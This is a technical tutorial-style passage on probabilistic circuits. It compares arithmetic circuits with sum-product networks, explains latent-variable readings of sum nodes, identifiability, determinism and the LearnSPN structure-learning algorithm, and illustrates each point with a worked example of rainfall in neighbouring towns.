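To convert the arithmetic circuit back, we give every edge below a sum a weight of 1. We then follow each parameter up to the nearest sum, multiply it into the weight of the edge that leads into that sum, and delete the parameter's leaf. The two 0.5s end up on the root's edges, and the 0.8 beside w2 ends up on an edge below one of the inner sums. We then replace each indicator with a distribution that puts all its probability on one value. If the circuit's root is a product, we first add a sum above it, with the product as its only child,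 so that every parameter has a sum to move to.

This leaves 13 nodes and 14 edges. Four of the products now have only one child, and deleting them leaves 9 nodes and 10 edges. The result is a correct sum-product network for the rain table, but it has three sums where the original had one. In place of a single leaf for X2, it has a sum of two certain leaves with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Merging each of these small sums into one leaf restores the original. The number of sums in a network therefore depends partly on how much its author chose to put in each leaf.

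Rooshenas proves by induction from the bottom up that every sum keeps its value when an arithmetic circuit is converted to a sum-product network, but the values of products can change. When both towns are wet, the product for a wet first town has the value 0.4 in the arithmetic circuit, because 0.5 is one of its factors. In the sum-product network its value is 0.8, because the 0.5 has moved to the edge above it. The 0.4 is the joint probability of rain in both towns, and the 0.8 is the conditional probability of rain in the second town given rain in the first.

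The 2014 paper correctly says that the sum-product network has "fewer or equal" nodes and edges. The thesis says "fewer", which is wrong for the circuit w1 × w2, because that circuit has no parameters to remove and so cannot shrink.

### Variables without a finite list of values

The conversion to an arithmetic circuit turns a leaf over a variable with k values into k products, which takes 3k edges, so a leaf with a thousand values needs 3,000. Rooshenas's proof therefore assumes that a constant bounds the number of values. For a count with no upper limit, such as the number of calls to a helpline, the sum would have infinitely many terms. The indicator form doesn't work for a continuous variable, because every exact value has probability zero and so every parameter would be zero.

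Sum-product networks can still handle such variables by using a whole distribution as a leaf. According to *Probabilistic Circuits for Variational Inference in Discrete Graphical Models* (2020), the common choices are Gaussian leaves for continuous variables and categorical leaves (tables of probabilities) for discrete ones. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) starts from the continuous case and treats discrete and mixed variables as an extension.

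Suppose X2 is the temperature in the second town. It is Gaussian with a mean of 12 °C when the first town is wet and 18 °C when it is dry, with a standard deviation of 3 °C in both cases. We replace the two X2 leaves with these densities and change nothing else. At 12 °C the densities are 0.133 and 0.018, so the chance that the first town is wet is 0.133 / (0.133 + 0.018), or about 0.88. The root now returns a density, which can exceed 1, and we get probabilities only by taking its ratios or integrals.

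If a question leaves the temperature open, each temperature leaf returns 1, as before. For a question about a temperature range, each of these leaves returns its integral over the range. The chance that the temperature is at most 12 °C is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.023, or about 0.26. This works because the integral of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the integrals, and the integral of a product is the product of the integrals when the factors share no variables. Broadrick, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Circuits for Cumulative Distribution Functions*, use the same two facts to turn any smooth and decomposable circuit for a density into one of the same size for the cumulative distribution, the probability that every variable is at most a given value, by changing only the leaves. The paper leaves open whether anything similar holds for discrete variables with infinitely many values.

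Outside finite domains, the equivalence holds in only one direction. Every smooth and decomposable arithmetic circuit is still a sum-product network, but a sum-product network with Gaussian leaves has no exact counterpart built from indicators and finitely many parameters. Dividing the temperature scale into bands and giving each band an indicator would only approximate it.

### Other polynomials for the same distribution

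Both conversions preserve the network polynomial, which has an indicator for every value of every variable. The previous section mentioned a second polynomial for binary variables, which uses 1 − x1 in place of the dry indicator. Broadrick and colleagues, in their comparison of polynomial encodings, add two more. The generating polynomial of the rain table is

0.4 + 0.1 × x1 + 0.1 × x2 + 0.4 × x1 × x2.

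In the generating polynomial, each probability is the coefficient of a term that lists the wet towns. We can get this polynomial from the network polynomial by setting both dry indicators to 1. The Fourier polynomial describes the distribution through the parity of each set of variables, meaning whether the set contains an odd or even number of ones. For binary variables, the earlier conversion result extends to all four polynomials, so a circuit for any one of them can be converted into a circuit for any other with only a polynomial increase in size.

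To get from the generating polynomial back to the network polynomial, we replace x1 with w1/d1 and x2 with w2/d2, and multiply everything by d1 × d2. The first term becomes 0.4 × d1 × d2, and the last becomes 0.4 × w1 × w2. A circuit that did this directly would divide by zero whenever a question fixes the first town as wet, because d1 is then 0. But Volker Strassen proved in 1973 that if a circuit with divisions computes a polynomial, some circuit with only additions and multiplications computes the same polynomial and is at most polynomially larger. For n variables, removing the divisions multiplies the size by about n².

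Agarwal and Bläser (2024), in *Probabilistic Generating Circuits – Demystified*, independently proved the binary equivalence. Earlier work had found distributions that have small generating circuits but need exponentially large decomposable circuits if the weights must be positive, which looked like an advantage of generating polynomials. Agarwal and Bläser trace this advantage to negative weights, which generating circuits allow and ordinary sum-product networks do not. Once both kinds of circuit may use negative weights, the advantage disappears.

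With more than two values per variable, the encodings come apart. The generating polynomial then uses powers, so that x1² stands for X1 = 2. Imagine n workers and n jobs, and write one sum per worker listing the jobs that worker can do. For two workers who can each do either of two jobs, the product of the sums is

(x1 + x2) × (x1 + x2) = x1² + 2 × x1 × x2 + x2².

The coefficient 2 counts the ways to give each job to exactly one worker. In general the coefficient of x1 × x2 × ... × xn is that count, which is #P-hard to compute. If no job suits more than three workers, the powers run from 0 to 3, so each variable has four values. The circuit is small, with one short sum per worker and a single product. But the probability that every variable equals 1 is the count divided by a known total, so that probability is #P-hard to compute too. Broadrick and colleagues conclude that even the probability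 of one full assignment is #P-hard for generating circuits with four or more values. Agarwal and Bläser prove that marginals are also #P-hard with four values. For three values they could show hardness only for questions that restrict each variable to a chosen subset of its values.

Arithmetic circuits and sum-product networks avoid this trouble because they use a separate indicator for each value and so don't need powers. Agarwal and Bläser show that circuits of this form stay tractable for any finite number of values, even with negative weights, provided that every term of the polynomial has exactly one indicator per variable. But with negative weights, a reader can no longer tell from the graph whether the circuit represents a distribution, and Agarwal and Bläser prove that checking this is computationally hard.

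### Deterministic circuits can be far larger

In practice, the two names usually refer to different kinds of circuit. The formula for the rain table above is also what a compiler would produce from the Bayesian network X1 → X2. Its root splits on the value of X1, and any full assignment sets either w1 or d1 to 0, so the circuit is deterministic. Rooshenas and Lowd note that arithmetic circuits compiled from graphical models are typically deterministic. The sums in most sum-product networks are mixtures, like the three types of day, and several components can be non-zero at once. Lowd and Domingos's algorithm for learning arithmetic circuits from data also enforces determinism, but the division is not exact, because some researchers have learned "selective" sum-product networks, which are deterministic too. The rain table has circuits of both kinds, so determinism is a property of the circuit,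 not of the distribution.

Every distribution over finitely many values has a deterministic circuit, since the network polynomial written out in full is one, but that circuit can be impractically large. In their separation theorem, Choi and Darwiche prove that some factors have smooth and decomposable circuits of polynomial size, but that every circuit for them that is also deterministic has exponential size.

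Their example is a grid of n by n bits. Call a row or column good if its number of ones is divisible by three. The function is true if the number of good rows is odd or the number of good columns is odd. One small circuit can check the rows by going through the grid row by row with a few running counts, much like the parity circuit in the previous section, and another can check the columns. Adding the two gives a circuit whose size is proportional to n², the number of bits. The sum is not deterministic, because some grids meet both conditions. Roughly speaking, a deterministic circuit would have to remove the overlap by keeping track of rows and columns together. Simone Bova and colleagues proved in 2016 that every deterministic and decomposable logical circuit for this function is exponentially large. Replacing sums with "or", products with "and" and positive parameters with "true" would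 turn a small deterministic arithmetic circuit into a small logical one, so no small deterministic arithmetic circuit exists either. The proof does not rely on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

Leland and Choi show that even a close approximation can require a large deterministic circuit. For a distribution built from the same function, any deterministic and decomposable circuit within a total variation distance of about 1/16 has exponential size. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The function is artificial, though, and neither result shows how often data from real applications require such large circuits.

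### Parameters that no table contains

Dropping determinism also makes compilation harder. When a compiler turns a Bayesian network into a deterministic circuit, every parameter comes from the network's tables. In the formula above, 0.8 is the table entry for rain in the second town given rain in the first. Choi and Darwiche show that a deterministic, smooth and decomposable circuit with those parameters always exists, so the compiler only has to find a good structure.

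Without determinism this guarantee fails, which they call parametric incompleteness. Take the factor that is 1 if A or B is true and 0 otherwise, so that its table contains only zeros and ones. A deterministic circuit for it is

a × (b + b̄) + ā × b.

A more symmetric attempt has one branch for A and one for B:

a × (b + b̄) + b × (a + ā).

When A and B are both true, both branches contribute, and the circuit returns 2. We can keep both branches if they share this case:

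a × (½b + b̄) + b × (½a + ā).

The circuit is now right for all four assignments, but it contains the number ½, which is nowhere in the table. A smooth and decomposable circuit that is not deterministic must have some parameter other than 0 or 1. In such a circuit, two complete subcircuits with non-zero coefficients cover the same assignment, and the coefficients for that assignment must add up to 1, so at least one of them lies strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem excludes trivial cases, where determinism fails only in parts of the circuit that never contribute anything. Building the smaller non-deterministic circuits for a graphical model may therefore require searching for parameter values as well as a structure, and Choi and Darwiche knew of no compiler that did so.

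### Finding the most probable assignment

Chan and Darwiche's 2006 algorithm for the most probable explanation replaces every sum in the circuit with a maximum. One upward pass then gives the largest probability, and tracing the winning branches downwards gives the assignment. It needs determinism to be correct. Consider a single variable, whether it rains in one town, and the circuit

0.4 × w + 0.3 × d + 0.3 × d.

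The algorithm compares 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and chooses rain. But the probability of a dry day is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the right answer is dry. The algorithm gets this wrong because it compares individual complete subcircuits, while the probability of an assignment is the sum over all its subcircuits. In a deterministic circuit, each possible assignment has exactly one subcircuit with a non-zero coefficient, so comparing subcircuits gives the same answer as comparing assignments.

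The mistake is easier to miss on the rain table. When the model uses three types of day, the algorithm compares 0.3 for fronts, 0.3 for high pressure and 0.1 for each combination on unsettled days. It correctly finds a tie between both towns being wet and both being dry, but gives each a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.4. On the deterministic circuit for the same table, it returns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

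In the one-variable circuit we could merge the two dry terms into 0.6 × d. For large circuits no such shortcut is likely to exist, because deciding whether any assignment has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete for smooth and decomposable circuits. Choi and Darwiche's proof starts from a naive Bayes network, in which one class variable is the only parent of all the others. This network has a small deterministic circuit. Setting the indicators of the class variable to 1 sums that variable out and leaves a small circuit for the rest, which is smooth and decomposable but in general not deterministic. Finding the most probable assignment in this new circuit means finding the most probable assignment to the other variables with the class summed out, which was already known to be NP-hard.

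Summing out a variable can make a deterministic circuit non-deterministic. In the deterministic rain circuit, setting w1 and d1 to 1 sums out the first town's weather, and both branches of the root are then non-zero whatever the weather in the second town. Shen, Choi and Darwiche (2016) prove in *Tractable Operations for Arithmetic Circuits of Probabilistic Models* that summing out a variable while keeping the circuit deterministic and decomposable is NP-hard.

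For graphical models, marginals belong to a harder class of problems than most probable explanations, yet a smooth and decomposable circuit makes marginals easy and leaves the most probable explanation hard. Choi and Darwiche explain this apparent paradox by the work of building the circuit. Anyone who can compile a graphical model into such a circuit can also find its most probable explanation, by compiling a somewhat larger model that encodes the question. The finished circuit can answer exponentially many marginal queries quickly, but not queries for the most probable explanation. A circuit learned from data has no model to recompile, so the difficulty remains.

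In 2011, Poon and Domingos mistakenly applied the maximum algorithm to sum-product networks that were not deterministic. Later papers corrected the error, including one from 2016 that Domingos co-wrote and one by Mauá and de Campos in 2017. The 2016 paper also gave a quick way to make any sum-product network deterministic, but Choi and Darwiche point out that the altered network computes a different factor, so its most probable assignments are in general not those of the original.

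With density leaves, even a correct most probable explanation can be misleading. Peharz mixes a Gaussian centred at −10 with weight 0.999 and a very narrow one centred at 9 with weight 0.001. The density is highest at 9, so 9 is the most probable explanation, although 99.9% of the probability lies around −10.

### What the conversions keep

Converting between an arithmetic circuit and a sum-product network over finite variables preserves the probability of every full and partial assignment and changes the size by at most a constant factor. The circuit stays smooth and decomposable. A deterministic circuit also stays deterministic, because neither conversion changes which branches contribute to a sum. Methods that work on one form therefore work on the other.

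The conversions do not preserve how the circuit was built. The formula for the rain table could have come from compiling X1 → X2, in which case the root's two branches correspond to the two values of an observed variable and 0.8 is an entry in a conditional table. It could also have come from an algorithm that sorted past days into two groups and estimated the probability of rain in each town within each group. The root would then be a mixture of two unnamed clusters, which happen to coincide with wet and dry days in the first town. The graph and the numbers would be the same in both cases.

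## Does each sum node stand for a hidden variable?

The sum at the root of the rain circuit has one branch for each type of day, and most researchers read every sum in a circuit this way. A sum with k children stands for a latent variable Z with k states. The weight of child j is the probability that Z = j, and child j is the distribution of the variables below it given Z = j. Adding up the weighted children sums out Z. Poon and Domingos described the sums in their networks this way, but the idea is older than circuits. A Gaussian mixture, a standard clustering tool, is a circuit with one sum and Gaussian leaves.

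To make the hidden variable explicit, we multiply each branch by an indicator for its state. With f for fronts, h for high pressure and u for unsettled days, the rain circuit becomes

0.3 × f × w1 × w2 + 0.3 × h × d1 × d2 + 0.4 × u × (0.5 × w1 + 0.5 × d1) × (0.5 × w2 + 0.5 × d2).

When f, h and u are all 1, this is the original circuit. If both towns are wet, the three branches contribute 0.3, 0 and 0.1, so the model's probability of a front is 0.75.

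Two methods rely on this reading. To draw a random day, we go down from the root, choosing one child at each sum according to the weights and following all the children of each product. The expectation-maximisation algorithm learns the weights by treating the hidden states as missing data. It computes probabilities like the 0.75 above for every data point, adjusts the weights to match them, and repeats. Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, found that the update Poon and Domingos had suggested would leave the weights unchanged, and derived a correct one. In 8,652 runs on 103 image data sets, the corrected algorithm never lowered the fit to the training data, apart from rounding errors. Both methods work whether or not the hidden states correspond to anything outside the model.

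### Independence within a branch

A circuit with two levels of hidden choice shows what the reading adds. Suppose that on 40% of days high pressure keeps three towns dry. On the other 60% a front passes, and the third town is wet with probability 0.9. Half of the fronts are warm, and then the first town is certainly wet and the second is wet with probability 0.9. The other half are cold, and the first two towns swap roles. The circuit is

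0.4 × d1 × d2 × d3 + 0.6 × (0.9 × w3 + 0.1 × d3) × S,

where S is the sum over the two types of front:

S = 0.5 × w1 × (0.9 × w2 + 0.1 × d2) + 0.5 × (0.9 × w1 + 0.1 × d1) × w2.

Zhao, Melibari and Poupart (2015) prove in *On the Relationship between Sum-Product Networks and Bayesian Networks* that, for any product in such a circuit, the groups of variables below its different children are independent given the choices made at the sums along a path from the root to that product. In the example, once we know that there is a front, the third town's weather is independent of the weather in the other two. If we also know that the front is warm, the first two towns are independent of each other. If we know only that there is a front, they are not quite independent, because both are wet with probability 0.9, while the product of their separate probabilities is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

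These independences are context-specific, since each holds for particular values of the hidden variables and different branches can split the variables differently. Under high pressure, all three towns are independent of one another, while under a front only the third is independent of the other two. But nobody observes the hidden variables, so nobody can test these independences directly on the data.

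### The type of front on a day without one

Each sum seems to define a variable, but the variable for the type of front has no clear meaning on high-pressure days, and this causes an error in the arithmetic. Suppose we multiply indicators m and c, for warm and cold fronts, into the two branches of S. Setting m to 1, c to 0 and all the other indicators to 1 gives a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 for "warm". The probability of "cold" is also 0.7, so the two add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

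The total is too large because the circuit is no longer smooth. The root's front branch now includes the type of front in its scope and the high-pressure branch does not, so the circuit counts the high-pressure days under both types. Peharz and colleagues point out that Poon and Domingos's version of the latent-variable reading has this defect whenever a branch higher up bypasses the sum in question.

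Their repair, which they call augmentation, adds a twin sum for S. The twin has only the indicators m and c as its children, with weights that add up to 1, and it goes into the branch that bypasses S. The high-pressure branch becomes

0.4 × d1 × d2 × d3 × (q × m + (1 − q) × c),

where q can be any number from 0 to 1. "Warm" now has probability 0.3 + 0.4q and "cold" has 0.7 − 0.4q, which add up to 1. When m and c are both 1, the twin equals 1 and the distribution of the weather is exactly what it was before.

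Peharz and colleagues prove that the result is a smooth and decomposable circuit over the observed and hidden variables together. Any set of choices at the sums above S leads to exactly one of S and its twin, so the weights of S are probabilities conditional on reaching S. In the example, 0.5 is the probability that a front is warm, given that there is one. The overall probability of the "warm" state can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on q. Weather data cannot determine q, because q has no effect on the weather. The hidden variables for the type of front and for whether there is a front are independent if q is 0.5, the same as the weight in S, and dependent otherwise.

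Augmentation is mainly a theoretical device, and there is seldom a reason to build the larger circuit. A chain of K sums, each a child of the one before, would gain K(K − 1)/2 edges for its twins alone.

### A bias towards shallow branches

The twin weights do affect the search for the most probable assignment. This search is hard in general when a circuit is not deterministic, so people often use the maximum algorithm as an approximation. In the three-town circuit, the most probable outcome is that all three towns are wet, with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486. The probability that all three are dry is 0.4. The maximum algorithm follows only one type of front, so it gives the front branch a value of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.243. Because this is less than 0.4, the algorithm wrongly chooses three dry towns.

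Peharz and colleagues call this tendency low-depth bias, and show that running the maximum algorithm on the original circuit amounts to running it on the augmented circuit with all of each twin's weight on one state. In our example, the front branch is multiplied by 0.5 for the choice of front type, but the high-pressure branch is not. With equal twin weights, the high-pressure branch is also multiplied by 0.5 and falls to 0.2, so the algorithm correctly chooses three wet towns.

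But equal weights are not always better. If warm fronts always wet the first two towns and cold fronts always leave them dry, the most probable outcome becomes three dry towns, with probability 0.43, against 0.27 for three wet ones. The original algorithm finds this outcome, while equal twin weights reduce the high-pressure branch to 0.2 and lead to the wrong answer.

In experiments on random circuits over four binary variables, the original algorithm and the version with equal twin weights both found the most probable assignment in 52 to 72 of every 100 circuits, depending on how the weights were drawn. Over sixteen variables, the original succeeded in 1 to 5 of every 100 and the equal-weight version in 0 to 4. The original was slightly better on average, but the paper warns against generalising from such similar circuits.

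### One table, many hidden variables

Augmentation fully defines each hidden variable within a given circuit. But different circuits can represent the same distribution, and their hidden variables can be quite different. Here are three decompositions of the rain table.

| Hidden variable | Weight of state | Chance of rain, first town | Chance of rain, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to X1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
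| | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Equal to X2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Type of day | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The towns are independent within every state, and each decomposition gives exactly the four probabilities in the table. But the decompositions classify the same day differently. If the first town is wet and the second dry, the day belongs to the wetter group when the hidden variable equals X1 and to the drier group when it equals X2. In the decomposition with three types of day, it must have been unsettled.

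Infinitely many hidden variables fit the table, and the first two decompositions are the ends of a continuous range of them. Suppose two types of day are equally common, with chances of rain of 0.5 + s and 0.5 − s in the first town, and 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t in the second. It then rains in both towns with probability 0.25 + st, so every pair with st = 0.15 reproduces the table. The hidden variable equals X1 when s = 0.5 and t = 0.3, and X2 when s = 0.3 and t = 0.5. Setting s = t ≈ 0.39 gives the chances of 0.89 and 0.11 mentioned at the start.

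Even for a single fixed circuit, Butz and colleagues list several ways to assign latent variables to the sums. Each sum can have its own variable, as in the work of Zhao and his co-authors, or one variable can stand for all the sums in the network. Butz and colleagues prefer an intermediate version, in which sums share a variable if they have the same scope and the same depth, counted as the number of sums on the longest path from the root.

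The paper's example is a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states in which each state produces one observation. A circuit for a chain of three two-state variables has five sums: one for the first hidden variable and two for each of the others, because their probabilities depend on the previous state. Treating each sum as a separate variable would give five variables, but grouping the sums that belong to the same variable recovers the original three. This works because the circuit came from such a chain. For a circuit learned from data, grouping the sums is an assumption about how the circuit might have arisen, and the paper describes the possible interpretations as "seemingly countless".

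### When the data determine the components

These examples might suggest that hidden components are always arbitrary, but a third observed variable can make a large difference. Add a third town to the two equally common types of day, with chances of rain 0.5 + v and 0.5 − v, and let all three towns be independent given the type. The covariance of two towns is the probability that both are wet minus the product of their separate probabilities. For the three pairs of towns, the covariances are st, sv and tv, all of which can be computed from the data. But then

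s² = (st × sv) / (tv),

so the data determine s, and t and v follow. If all three covariances are 0.15, s is about 0.39. If the covariance of the second and third towns is 0.09 instead, s is 0.5, and the hidden variable equals X1. The sign of s is still free, but changing it only swaps the names of the two types. If the types may have different frequencies, the probability that all three towns are wet supplies the missing equation.

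Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove a general version using J. Kruskal's theorem on three-way tables. Suppose a latent variable has r states and three observed variables are independent given it. Each observed variable contributes the smaller of r and its number of values. If the three contributions add up to at least 2r + 2, the distribution generically determines the weights and the components, up to relabelling. For two states and three binary variables, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, exactly the minimum required. With only two binary variables, the third can be treated as a constant with one value, so the sum is 5 and falls short of the condition.

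Larger models can satisfy the condition by combining their observed variables into three groups. If the variables are binary, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 of them are enough for r hidden states. Three variables are enough for two hidden states, five for three or four, and seventeen for 256.

"Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like the exact cancellations discussed for graphical models. One exception is a model in which two states have identical distributions, because weight can move from one to the other without changing the model's distribution. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of free probabilities is not a safe test. Allman and colleagues describe a model with three states and four binary variables that has 14 parameters and 15 free probabilities, yet infinitely many parameter settings give the same distribution.

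The theorem also assumes that we know the exact distribution and the number of states, so we cannot use it to find out whether there are two types of day or three.

### How far this reaches into deep circuits

The theorem is about one hidden variable with independent observations below it, but a deep circuit has sums below its sums. The theorem can still apply to a sum whose children all split the variables into the same three groups, if we treat each group as a single variable with many values. We can then repeat the argument within each group, but it fails near the bottom of the circuit, where a sum may cover only two variables, like the rain table, or only one. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to sums like the root of the three-town circuit, whose branches split the variables in different ways. Twin weights are never identifiable, since they do not affect the observed distribution.

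A deep model can still have identifiable parameters. Allman and colleagues show that the parameters of a hidden Markov model with r hidden states are generically identifiable from 2r − 1 consecutive observations, and from fewer if each observation can take more than two values. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) uses related arguments about three-way tables to prove identifiability for models with several layers of discrete latent variables. These proofs rely on a fixed pattern of connections between the hidden and observed variables, so they do not cover circuits whose structure an algorithm chose.

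### Do trained circuits use their states?

Even if the data determine the components in principle, training may not find them. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* measures how much circuits use their hidden states. The circuits are hidden Chow-Liu trees, in which hidden variables form a tree with the observed variables attached to it. The experiments used 16 by 16 crops of small ImageNet photographs and varied the number of states per hidden variable from 16 to 2,048, keeping the tree and training procedure the same.

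The study's main measure is mutual information, which is how many bits of information one group of variables gives about another. In the rain table it is 0.28 bits. If two groups of pixels are independent given a latent variable with h states, their mutual information is at most log₂ h bits, because all the information one group gives about the other must pass through that variable. Doubling the number of states therefore raises the limit by one bit, but in the trained circuits the average mutual information rose by only 0.23 bits per doubling. With 2,048 states the limit was 11 bits, and the circuits captured an average of 3.62. A neural estimate of a lower bound on the dependence in the photographs averaged 8.37 bits, so there was more dependence for the circuits to learn.

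The starting point of training partly explains this. The study proves that if all the states start with identical parameters and equal weights, the usual learning methods keep them identical throughout training. The circuit then has h states, but its mixture is equivalent to a single component and captures no dependence between the two groups. Training therefore has to start from unequal values.

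In a run with 256 states, the study tracked how strongly each image favored particular states of one latent variable. The typical uncertainty fell from the equivalent of about 23 equally likely states at the start to between three and four after 50 updates. But only 23% of images had the same most probable state at update 400 as at update 50, and 48% had the same one at update 800 as at update 400. Early in training, the model can therefore confidently assign an image to one state and later assign it to another.

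The study also compared random starting values with values derived from a separate neural network, which make the states initially reflect meaningful groups of images. One fixed recipe for random starts gave a better final fit at five of the seven sizes tested, so a circuit can fit well without starting from meaningful states. Choosing both the tree and the starting values based on early measurements of state use improved the fit by about 9 to 12 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits), on totals of around 2,500. All the mutual information results come from one type of circuit and one collection of images, and other structures may use their states better.

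### Negative weights

A weighted sum can be a valid distribution even if some weights are negative, but it is then no longer a mixture. The rain table is also

1.6 × (0.5 × w1 + 0.5 × d1) × (0.5 × w2 + 0.5 × d2) − 0.3 × w1 × d2 − 0.3 × d1 × w2.

The first term gives 0.4 to every cell, and the other two lower the value to 0.1 in the cells where the towns differ. A type of day cannot make up 160% of days or −30% of them, so these branches are not states of a hidden variable.

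*Learning Negative Mixture Models by Tensor Decompositions* (2014) shows that we can always write such a model as a difference of two ordinary mixtures by grouping its positive and negative terms. We can then draw samples by rejection. In the example, we draw a day on which each town has an independent 50% chance of rain, keep it if the towns agree, and keep it only one time in four if they differ. This gives the right distribution, but the negative terms only determine which days to discard.

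Another approach allows negative weights inside a circuit and squares its output, which ensures that no probability is negative. Consider the sum

2 × (w1 + d1) × (w2 + d2) − (w1 × d2 + d1 × w2).

It equals 2 when the towns agree and 1 when they differ. The squares, 4 and 1, add up to 10 over the four cells, and dividing by 10 gives the rain table again. *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* (Wang and Van den Broeck, 2024) points out that the meaning of the hidden variable now depends on when we sum it out. If we sum the two branches and then square, we get the rain table. For a day on which the towns differ, this is (2 − 1)² = 4 − 4 + 1, and the −4 comes from multiplying the two branches together, so we can't assign it to either one. If we square each branch and then sum, we get 5 when the towns differ and 4 when they agree. This is an ordinary mixture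 with positive weights, but the towns now differ on 56% of days instead of 20%.

Researchers accept this loss of meaning because, for some distributions, squared circuits can be exponentially smaller than circuits with only positive weights. Wang and Van den Broeck prove that for other distributions the positive circuits are exponentially smaller. Both results are for circuits in which products with the same scope always split it in the same way. Wang and Van den Broeck therefore propose a model that sums some hidden variables inside the square and others outside it. For each setting of the outside variables, the squared part is never negative, so after normalising we can still read these variables as the hidden states of a mixture. The variables inside the square cannot be read this way, because their branches can cancel one another.

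## How does a learned mixture differ from a conditional-independence graph?

Suppose the valley has ten towns instead of two, and still has three types of day: fronts, high pressure and unsettled weather. If the towns are independent once we know the type of day, a single sum over three products represents their joint distribution. It needs two free weights and a chance of rain for each town on each type of day, or 2 + 3 × 10 = 32 parameters. The model has no direct connections between towns, so rain in the first town is informative about the tenth only because it makes a front more likely.

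A Markov network over the same towns has edges between the towns instead of types of day, perhaps linking each town to the next along the valley. Rooshenas and Lowd call such edges direct interactions, and dependences that run through a hidden variable indirect interactions. Most algorithms that learn sum-product networks look for indirect interactions, while those that learn arithmetic circuits mostly grew out of work on graphical models and look for direct ones.

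### The cost of converting one into the other

Summing out the type of day doesn't change the probabilities of the towns' weather, but the resulting Markov network generally has an edge between every two towns. Suppose fronts bring rain everywhere, high pressure keeps every town dry, and each town has a 50% chance of rain on unsettled days, as before. If we know that eight of the towns are wet, the ninth is wet with probability 0.997, because there is almost certainly a front. If we then learn that the tenth town is dry, the day must be unsettled, and the ninth town's chance of rain falls to 0.5. So the ninth and tenth towns are dependent given all the others. The same argument works for every pair, so the graph needs all 45 edges.

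Rooshenas and Lowd note that this is typical of mixtures. A general distribution over ten binary variables on a complete graph has 1,023 free parameters. The distribution of the weather in the ten towns has only 32, but the graph cannot show that.

A graph learned from real data might well have fewer edges, because the evidence for each one is rare. It comes from days when the other eight towns agree and at least one of the two towns joined by the edge differs from them, which happens about once in 430 days. With a few years of records, a learner might leave the edge out because of the limited data, not because of the weather.

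Conversion in the other direction is also difficult. Rooshenas and Lowd consider a Markov network over a 6-by-6 grid of binary variables, with 60 edges joining neighbouring variables. If we fix the six variables in one column, the parts of the grid on either side become independent, so a circuit can start with a sum that has one child for each of the column's 2^6 = 64 combinations. To learn this circuit by clustering, an algorithm would have to find exactly those 64 clusters. Clustering groups rows of data that are similar overall, but the rows in one of these clusters agree on six variables and may differ on the other thirty. The next level is harder still because it has 64 separate clustering problems, each with about 1/64 of the data. With 16,000 rows, each problem would have 250, and a further 64-way split would leave about four rows per cluster.

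### How LearnSPN builds a mixture

*Learning the Structure of Sum-Product Networks* (2013), by Robert Gens and Pedro Domingos, introduced the algorithm LearnSPN. Ghandi, Quost and de Campos (2024), in *Soft Learning Probabilistic Circuits*, still called it a "gold standard" for learning circuits. It works on a table of data with one row per observation and one column per variable, and repeatedly cuts the table into smaller blocks:

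1. If a block has only one column, LearnSPN estimates that variable's distribution and makes it a leaf.
2. Otherwise it tests every pair of columns for independence and links the pairs that fail. If this leaves two or more unconnected groups of columns, it creates a product with one child per group and starts again on each.
3. If all the columns are connected, it clusters the rows by similarity. It creates a sum with one child per cluster, weighted by the cluster's share of the rows, and starts again on each.
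4. If a block has too few rows, or clustering finds only one group, it treats all the columns as independent.

Suppose we have 1,000 days of records from two towns in the proportions of the rain table: 400 days with both towns wet, 400 with both dry and 100 of each mixed kind. If the towns were independent, we would expect 250 days of each kind. The usual chi-square statistic is 360, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so LearnSPN clusters the rows instead of splitting the columns. With k-means, a standard method that assigns each row to the nearest cluster average, the best two clusters are the days when the first town is wet and the days when it is dry. The first town's weather is constant within each cluster, so the columns pass the independence test. The result is the seven-node sum-product network from the section on arithmetic circuits.

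But clustering by the second town's weather is equally good. In a real sample, a few more or fewer days of one kind, or the random starting point of the clustering, will decide between them. Two samples from the same valley can therefore give networks whose roots split on different towns, although their distributions are almost identical.

### When the clusters are real

The algorithm's choice was arbitrary in this example because the data could not determine the hidden variable. With a third town, the data can determine it. Suppose, as in the previous section, that there are two equally common types of day, and that each of the three towns has a 0.89 chance of rain on one type and a 0.11 chance on the other. Out of 1,000 days, we would expect about 350 with all three towns wet, 350 with all three dry and 50 of each of the six mixed combinations.

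The best two clusters for k-means are now the days when most towns are wet and the days when most are dry. These roughly match the two types of day, but the first cluster also contains some days of the drier type on which two towns happened to be wet, and it lacks some days of the wetter type. In this cluster each town is wet on 90% of days, and any two towns are both wet on 80%, whereas independence would require 81%. The chi-square statistic is 6.2 with 1,000 days and 62 with 10,000. LearnSPN therefore rejects independence and clusters again, and any further sums it creates have no counterpart in the model that generated the data.

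Ghandi and colleagues trace this kind of error to assigning each row to a single cluster. Their alternative, SoftLearn, divides each row among the clusters in proportion to how well it fits them. A day with two wet towns would then count as 0.89 of a wetter-type day and 0.11 of a drier-type day, and with these correct shares the towns are independent within each type. SoftLearn had better likelihoods than LearnSPN in many of their experiments.

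Testing columns in pairs can also miss a dependence. In the first section's example of a light with two switches, any two of the three variables are independent. LearnSPN would find no dependent pairs and return a product of three fair coin tosses, which gives a probability of 1/8 to each of the eight combinations, although four of them never occur. Learners that add one direct dependence at a time miss it too, because neither switch on its own improves the prediction of the light.

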